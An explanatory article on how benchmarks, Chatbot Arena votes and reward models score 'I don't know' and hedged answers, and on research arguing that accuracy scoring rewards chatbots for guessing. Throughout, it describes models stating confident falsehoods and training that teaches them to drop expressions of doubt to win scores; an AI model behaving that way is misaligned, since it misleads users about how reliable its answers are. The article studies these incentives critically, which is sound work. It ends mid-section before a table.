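# How benchmarks and preference votes penalize "I don't know" and hedged answers

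## How tests and preference votes score an answer, a hedge and "I don't know"

Developers, buyers and researchers compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two main ways. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, where a model's headline score is usually the share it gets right. The other is the preference vote, in which a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Both kinds of score feed public rankings called leaderboards, and developers use them when deciding how to train a model and which version to release.

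In both benchmarks and preference votes, someone has to decide how much "I don't know" or a hedged answer is worth. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. A voter could treat the same reply as honest or as useless. If both kinds of scoring favour models that always sound sure, they may also push models towards making false statements.

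### Abstention, hedging and refusal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the birthday of a little-known mathematician. If it replies "I don't know", it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer because it lacks the knowledge. If it replies "probably 10 September, but I'm not certain", it hedges, meaning that it gives an answer but marks it as uncertain. A refusal is any reply that declines the request. The reason may be policy (the chatbot does not give out personal details), ability (it cannot open a web page) or missing knowledge, in which case the refusal is an abstention. Datasets often count all these refusals together, so a figure for "refusals" may include many abstentions or very few.

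The fourth possibility is that the chatbot makes up a date. This is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that company researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, they got three wrong dates. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, such as DeepSeek's "Perfect Guard Group Buy", instead of abstaining or asking for more context.

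Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be right, so it matters how well the model can judge that. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If two models each answer 100 questions and claim 80% confidence every time, the one that gets 80 right is calibrated and the one that gets 50 right is overconfident. Calibration differs from knowledge, though. A model that gets 20 right and claims 20% confidence is also calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that answers every question wrongly but is perfectly calibrated because it reports 0% confidence each time.

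### What a wrong answer costs

Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. The alternative also gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, but it subtracts an error penalty of L points for a wrong answer. Accuracy scoring is the case L = 0.

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. If it answers, it gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

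p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice only if p − (1 − p)L > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. For each of four penalties, the table gives t and the expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Expected score of answering at p = 0.6 |
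|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

With L = 0 the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. In the birthday example, a model that has no idea and names a date has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, ignoring leap years. Under accuracy scoring, the guess earns an average of 1/365 of a point, about 0.003, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing never loses points, and the small gains add up over thousands of questions. With L = 1, the same guess scores an average of 1/365 − 364/365, or about −0.995. A penalty of just 1/364 of a point would be enough to cancel the average gain from guessing. Scoring with L = 1 is also called net score, because it equals the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

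A penalty for wrong answers must be larger on multiple-choice tests to have any effect. With four options, the most likely one always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so guessing is the better choice on every question if the penalty L is below 1/3.

Examiners can get the same result without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstentions. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and t if it abstains, so it should answer when p > t, as before. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale to the one with negative marks. At t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3, which is the scale with L = 3. The same conversion applies to every model's average, so the ranking does not change. Kalai and colleagues used the partial-credit version in their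 experiments because it is easier to explain: if abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Whether to state the scoring rule in the question is a separate choice, and most benchmarks leave it out.

The threshold rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher, worked on machines that recognise printed characters, where a "reject" meant that the machine withheld its decision and passed the character on for a rescan or for a person to look at. His 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejects, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, gives the optimum rule: reject whenever the probability of the likeliest class falls below a fixed level. No other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer characters. Chow set the level from three costs, those of an error, a reject and a correct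 recognition. If they are L, 0 and −1, the level comes out at L/(1 + L). (Chow's own t is one minus the t used here, and he credited the derivation to an earlier paper of his from 1957.)

Chow also pointed out that rejects rarely replace errors one for one, because the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly. A chatbot that becomes more cautious likewise gives up some right answers along with the wrong ones, and only the lost right answers change its accuracy score. A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy has the same form whether one sets a penalty for abstaining, caps the risk of error and maximises coverage, or fixes the coverage and minimises the risk. In each case, the model answers where the expected loss is below some cutoff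 and abstains where it is above.

These calculations assume that p is known, but a chatbot has only its own estimate, and overconfidence can lower its score. Suppose a model believes it is 90% likely to be right on a batch of questions where it is really right 60% of the time. With L = 3, it expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points per question, so it answers. It actually averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. A score with an error penalty therefore depends on both knowledge and calibration, and a poor score alone doesn't show which is lacking.

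### SimpleQA

Several studies of abstention use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single answer that should not change over time. To make the set hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and the team dropped those where the two answers differed. From a further check of 1,000 questions, they estimate that about 3% of the set is faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagree.

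A language model grades each reply against the reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the question is about the names of Barack Obama's children, it grades a reply like "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct. It grades a reply that says a child may be named James, and advises the user to check, as incorrect. A model that marks its doubtful answers as doubtful therefore gets the same grade as one that states them flatly, even though a user would be much better off with the first. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own three-way scoring, which has no category for "I would guess".

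The "not attempted" category covers "I don't know", replies that tell the user to search the web, and figures too vague to confirm or contradict the reference. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), a paper about storing context in a model's own parameters, still put uncertainty, vagueness and explicit refusal under one label.

Wei and colleagues' results for 2024 models show how much the choice of score matters. The net score in the last column is calculated from their percentages.

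| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy, and GPT-4o mini beats Claude 3 Haiku, but both orders reverse on net score. All four models would have had a higher net score by answering nothing, which scores zero, though this reflects the difficulty of the questions as much as the models themselves.

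Wei and colleagues report accuracy alongside an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They admit that the F-score has a loophole, because a model that is at least 50% sure always gains by guessing. Their formula implies a wider loophole, since a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. To fix this, they suggest an error penalty and give L = 9 as an example. None of the models they tested would have scored above zero with that penalty.

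They also used the questions to check calibration, by asking each model for its best guess and a confidence percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were more accurate, but the models consistently overstated their confidence.

### Votes, ratings and reward models

The best-known source of preference votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets replies from two chatbots, labelled only A and B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the chatbots' names after the vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025.

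To get from votes to a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, set it out. Each chatbot m has a rating ξ<sub>m</sub>, and the probability that m beats another chatbot m′ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ξ<sub>m</sub> − ξ<sub>m′</sub>)</sup>).

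Two models with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 1.1 raises the higher-rated model's chance to about 75%. The site chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Earlier versions of the leaderboard used Elo scores, as chess does, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry ratings because they are better for statistical estimation. The formula does not include whether a reply is true, how long it is or how well it is formatted, although the site later added a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

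Developers also use preference votes in training. They train a reward model on the votes to predict which reply people prefer. The model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, and training raises that number for the replies that won. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula here too, but to compare two replies instead of two chatbots. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes this use as less straightforward than ranking chatbots, each of which appears in many comparisons. The developer then trains a chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. So if voters dislike "I'm not sure", the chatbot can learn to avoid saying it, even if nobody intended that.

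Unlike a SimpleQA grader, an Arena voter has no answer key. This is partly by design, because Chiang and colleagues built the site for the many everyday requests that have no single right answer. They also found that visitors' votes agree well with those of expert raters. But people often ask a question because they do not know the answer. Chen and colleagues model a vote as a comparison of perceived quality, which depends in part on how closely the voter examines each reply. A voter who misses a false statement will not mark the chatbot down for it.

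Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Voters were more consistent about which reply was better than about whether either was good enough. When both chatbots reply "I don't know", the vote depends mainly on whether the voter considers that reply good enough.

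In the Arena, chatbot A might answer the birthday question with "10 September" while chatbot B replies "I don't know". On a test with an answer key and L = 1, A would lose a point 364 times out of 365. An Arena visitor who has never heard of the mathematician sees that A answered the question and B did not, and would have to look up the date to find out that A had invented it.

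## The argument that accuracy scoring makes models guess

If a wrong birthday and "I don't know" both score zero, a model loses no points by guessing a date. This is central to Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why chatbots state falsehoods. They posted it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is a computer scientist at Georgia Tech.

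The explanation has two parts that need to be checked separately. The first is a set of theorems about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. These theorems would hold even without leaderboards. The second part concerns post-training, when developers turn the pretrained model into a useful assistant. They could in principle remove the pretrained model's false statements at this stage, but many survive, which Kalai's team blames on accuracy scoring.

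### Why pretraining produces errors

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites sentences from an error-free library. Proving that a well-trained model must make errors is therefore not trivial. Kalai and colleagues prove it by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of telling true statements from false ones.

Take all plausible texts and split them into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Now set up a sorting test. Half of its items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise.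 The first theorem is then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate here is the probability that the model, writing freely, produces an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model assigns to texts above the cutoff and how often those texts occur.

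The factor of 2 arises because errors and real text each make up half of the sorting test. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the valid texts that the model wrongly rejects make up a share q of real text, they make up q/2 of the test. A model with a small δ also puts about q of its own probability below the cutoff. Nearly all of that must fall on errors, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the cutoff gets at most 1/|E|.

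The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model never saw a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is right about the 364 false dates and wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

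A model that always says "I don't know" puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in real text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero. Pretraining discourages this because its objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. Suppose one multiplies the probabilities of all texts above the cutoff by a factor s, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the loss changes at a rate of magnitude δ. As long as δ is above zero, some small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so a model at the end of training should have a small δ. OpenAI's preprint reproduces a chart from the GPT-4 technical report that fits this account. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

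### Facts that appear only once

A further theorem covers facts with no pattern to them. It assumes that each question has one right answer, random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and only one way of writing it. The training text answers some questions correctly and others with "I don't know", but never wrongly. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. Let sr be the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

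error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Singletons matter because the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species just once should expect to meet more unfamiliar ones. In the same way, a high singleton rate means that many questions lie outside the training text. Training cannot depend on the answer to a question it never covered, so the proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues treats that answer as if it were chosen after training. On average, the sorting test is then a coin toss for those questions, with a misclassification rate of one half, and doubling that rate gives an error nearly every time.

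In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Even if δ is zero, the correction terms lower this figure by about one percentage point with a billion training examples (N) and 364 wrong dates, and by about twelve points with a million examples.

Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to sr, so the bound cannot be much higher. The model memorises every answer in its training text. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text therefore does not solve the problem, because the model learns how often people decline a question, which is unrelated to which answers it was trained on.

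These assumptions do not hold in practice. Training text contains errors, and users do not ask questions in the proportions in which the text answers them. The authors expect both departures to raise the error rate. Many real facts also follow partial patterns, which should lower it. Singletons cannot account for every kind of hallucination. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, yet people advertise their publications on web pages, CVs and in other papers, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, meaning one that represents the facts badly even though they were in the training text. OpenAI's preprint gives letter counting as another case. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one.

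Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which *PNAS* published in February 2026. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film facts from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied how often facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the slope one would expect from the singleton rate alone, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it from the singleton rate.

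They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. To test the calibration term, they deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating a few training examples many times. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples tenfold in the last third of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, though it kept improving without the repetition. The effect also depended on when the examples were repeated, which the theorem does not predict. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and only early repetition reduced their hallucination, by 8–10%.

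These results support the direction of the prediction, but they come from small, old models and artificial facts. Miao and Kearns did not try to confirm the exact coefficients, which varied from model to model. The article lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the article tests.

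### Why abstaining never pays under accuracy scoring

The second half of the argument begins with Observation 1, that abstaining is never the best response under accuracy scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

An abstention always scores 0. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one must be correct, so their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a probability above zero, and giving it scores more than zero on average, which beats abstaining. OpenAI's preprint points out that this argument still holds with web search, because guessing still scores better on average whenever a search fails to settle the question.

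To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks in June 2025. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are influential tests with their own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores a reply | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
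| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions across many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following writing instructions | Pass or fail on each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real chats | Model grader, 1 to 10 | Partial |
| BBH | 23 tasks from the BIG-bench collection | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
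| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 real software problems | Whether the fix passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for an abstention. WildBench does give some, but its rubric may still score a bluff higher. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A plain "I don't know" seems to belong in the lower band, but this is the authors' interpretation of the rubric, and they did not submit abstentions for grading.

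The count is persuasive evidence of what was standard in mid-2025, but the objection applies more to some of the nine tests than to others. IFEval uses instructions such as writing a 300-word summary without commas, where a model hardly needs to say that it doesn't know. The objection is stronger for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which have many questions that a model may be unable to answer. It also applies to SWE-bench, which counts both "I couldn't fix this" and a broken fix as failures, though a programmer would usually prefer the first. HELM as a whole includes tests that accept "I don't know", such as BBQ, a test of social bias in which many questions lack the information needed to answer them. But BBQ appears on a safety leaderboard, separate from HELM's main ranking.

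Humanity's Last Exam also reports each model's calibration error. In mid-2025 most models had a calibration error above 70%, and all had accuracy below 30%. The exam's creators suggest that a high calibration error may point to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reject it as a measure of hallucination because a model can have either one without the other. Their earlier example, the always-wrong model that reports 0% confidence, has no calibration error, while a model that is always right but reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100% without stating anything false. They add that in many applications it may be better to withhold a low-confidence answer than to show it, particularly to users who disregard warnings.

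The always-wrong model is an awkward example because the same paper defines hallucinations as confident falsehoods, and an answer given with 0% confidence is hardly confident. The always-right model is enough to make the point. Calibration error is a useful measure of how well a model estimates its chances of being right, but a developer can reduce it without removing any false answers.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

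Kalai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and honesty with two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They ran both on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Prompt | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Plain question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
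| o4-mini | Plain question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

With the plain question, accuracy ranks o4-mini first by 4.6 points, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Now subtract L points for each error. GPT-5-mini comes out ahead when

16.0 − 20.8L > 20.6 − 76.8L,

which simplifies to 56.0L > 4.6, or L > 0.082. Any penalty above about a twelfth of a point reverses the order. The matching confidence threshold is 7.6%, so o4-mini deserves first place only if an answer is worth giving when it has a one-in-thirteen chance of being right. At L = 1 the scores are −4.8 and −56.2.

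These figures come from *Nature*. OpenAI's September 2025 blog post uses the numbers in the GPT-5 system card, where GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. With those numbers, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini at an even smaller penalty, about 0.04 per wrong answer.

In the runs with the added line, GPT-5-mini had to guess, and it overtook o4-mini in accuracy. This shows that its lower accuracy without the line was not due to knowing less. Guessing raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right.

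### From an incentive to a cause

GPT-5-mini is good evidence that accuracy scoring can rank models badly, but it is also the hardest model to reconcile with the claim that such scoring makes models guess. It left 63% of these questions unanswered, and OpenAI released it while the accuracy leaderboards were all still in place. In OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA tests, an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, left 75% of the questions unanswered, while GPT-4o left 1%. Both companies faced the same public benchmarks, so something else must explain much of the difference between their models.

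Accuracy scoring could affect a model's behaviour in two ways. One is selection, where developers compare several versions of a model and keep the one with the best scores. The *Nature* paper relies mainly on this explanation. Kalai and colleagues write that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, and three of them had first-hand experience of a laboratory, but they give no records of how any laboratory chose between versions. Their nearest evidence is an experiment in which a simple technique for reducing hallucination also lowered the accuracy of all four models they tried, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique.

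Training itself can also make models guess, if it gives no reward for abstaining. Vempala, who wrote the paper with three OpenAI researchers, made this stronger claim in a talk, saying that post-training penalises "I don't know" as badly as errors. If so, a model would learn to guess even if its developers never looked at a leaderboard. But he supported the claim with public benchmarks rather than the rewards companies use, which are mostly not public. Researchers can test the claim directly by changing only the reward in a training run.

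Companies also train models for qualities that accuracy leaderboards don't measure. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI acknowledges in its blog post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and calls them one reason hallucinations persist. The paper's title also became narrower between versions. The preprint's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggests a full explanation. The *Nature* title says only that evaluating models for accuracy "incentivizes" hallucinations, which the evidence supports.

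### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Some critics think better scoring could not solve the problem. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) wrote *Incentives or Ontology?* as a direct rebuttal of the preprint. They regard hallucination as an "architectural inevitability" of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, rather than a failure of optimisation.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. They number all possible models and questions, then define the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. They do accept that benchmarks reward confident fabrication, and list this as one of four sources of hallucination.

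OpenAI's preprint already contains an answer to both. A program that answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. A transformer could also avoid hallucinating, at least in the trivial case where it always abstains. The numbering argument treats every reply as an answer, but a model that replies "I don't know" to its own difficult question has not stated a falsehood. The argument does establish that no model can answer every question correctly, and OpenAI makes the same point about accuracy in its blog post.

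The reply doesn't account for the usefulness lost by abstaining. A program that answers only from its database avoids hallucination because it declines to answer nearly every question. Whether a useful chatbot can avoid hallucination depends on how well it can identify the answers it is likely to get wrong.

### Other explanations of why models guess

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that current models are not good enough at recognizing which answers to withhold. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

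The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found that models in the studies they reviewed mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and negligible only at 0.95 or more.

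If the 5% is a share of all questions, the simulated model goes from 75 right and 25 wrong answers out of 100 to 36 right and 5 wrong. Its accuracy falls by about half, and its net score drops from 50 to 31. The cautious version scores higher only if L is above about 2. Developers may reject that trade for reasons other than leaderboard rank, since many users would also miss the 39 correct answers. GPT-5-mini's results look similar. When it didn't have to guess, it gave 27% as many wrong answers as when it did, but only 73% as many right ones.

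The two explanations can both be true. When a model is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining loses many correct answers along with the errors it avoids, and accuracy scoring counts only the lost correct answers. The explanations suggest different remedies, since a new scoring rule can change how often a model abstains but cannot by itself improve the model's ability to recognize its wrong answers. OpenAI's post is more optimistic about this ability, arguing that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. It gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so. That case is easy because the model can decline every question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has to judge each answer separately, as the post acknowledges.

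Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside models for the decision to answer or abstain. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, both answerable questions and questions that have no answer or lack the information needed. Before a model writes anything, it has a score for every possible first word or word fragment. Nguyen's team took the highest score among openings that lead into an answer and subtracted the highest among openings that lead into something like "I don't know". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but on average it still favoured answering for 27% of them.

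Nguyen and colleagues switched model components on and off and traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components that push towards answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the later ones by up to three times reduced wrongly answered questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised wrongly declined ones from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that read the same components did better, raising the share of correct decisions by 12 points and cutting the share of wrongly declined questions to 13%.

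So these models had information about when to abstain but did not use it, which is a more hopeful finding than that of Yona's team. However, Nguyen and colleagues studied different questions, ones that nobody could answer from the information given, and they say their account does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Their account also does not explain why training produced models with such weak mechanisms for holding back an answer. For that, they cite the claim by Kalai's team that training and evaluation tend to reward guessing.

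Models can also make mistakes about things they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes some errors to associations that are very common in the training text. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there, presumably because short distances and walking appear together so often. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a second test, models had to decide which of two similar scientists fit a description. They often chose the wrong one even when they could correctly answer a separate question about the deciding fact.

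Both tests made the models choose between two options, so they cannot show whether a model would have abstained if allowed. They do show that missing knowledge is not the only source of confident errors. OpenAI's preprint includes such cases under distribution shift, where a question differs from the model's training data, and gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead. An error penalty encourages a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but it will not prevent errors the model makes with confidence, such as advising someone to walk to the car wash.

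When a model doubts its answer, Yona and colleagues propose that it give the answer with a hedge that matches its uncertainty, instead of guessing without warning or abstaining. For instance, it should sound unsure when it would probably answer differently if asked again. The user then keeps the 39 correct answers from the simulation, along with wrong ones that carry a warning. SimpleQA's grader would give no credit for that warning.

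## How human raters and reward models treat hedged answers

SimpleQA's grader ignores a warning such as "I'm not sure", but a person comparing two replies can count it for or against the chatbot. Researchers have studied this effect using three measures that are easy to confuse. Some measure preference (which reply people pick or rate higher), while others measure belief (how likely people think an answer is to be right) or reliance (whether people act on an answer without checking it). In the birthday example, a reader might look up a date that comes with "probably" but use one that comes without it. The hedge is meant to prompt that check, and the same reader could still prefer the hedged reply. Votes and reward models record only preference, though a voter's belief about whether an answer is right can affect that preference.

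### Hedges in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched existing preference data for signs that raters dislike hedges. To build the search, they put multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families and read the replies for phrases that express doubt or certainty. They turned these phrases into text patterns, checked random samples by hand, and revised the patterns over six rounds until more than 90% of the matches were right. The final list had 105 hedges, which they call "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure", and 76 "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain".

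They then ran the patterns over four datasets that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Each item in these datasets pairs a chosen text with a rejected one.

| Type of phrase | Share of chosen texts with it | Share of rejected texts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

There are as many chosen texts as rejected ones, so a text with a weakener won about 47% of the time and a text with a strengthener about 48%, which are small effects. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts, those with neither kind of phrase, 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not towards certainty. But texts with either kind of phrase lost to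 plain texts by the same margin, so the evidence that raters especially dislike doubt is the 8% gap between texts with weakeners and texts with strengtheners.

These counts also don't show that texts lost votes because of their hedges, since hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Zhou's team did not report a comparison of equally correct texts, and their multiple-choice tests suggest such a comparison would matter. In those tests, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, where guessing would give 25%. A rater who knew nothing about the subject and always picked the more confident of two conflicting answers would therefore pick the right one more often than the wrong one. One of the datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so some of the choices may not come from people.

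A hedged reply can also be less useful. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told a Cohere chatbot to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and asked it how to make sloe gin. It replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead. Someone who wanted a sloe gin recipe would vote against that reply however they felt about hedging.

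### Confident wording and missed errors

The sloe gin question comes from an experiment on 1,500 replies by five chatbots, which were asked to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone with a hidden instruction, one version asking for a cautious, uncertain reply and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked each reply for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of replies in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

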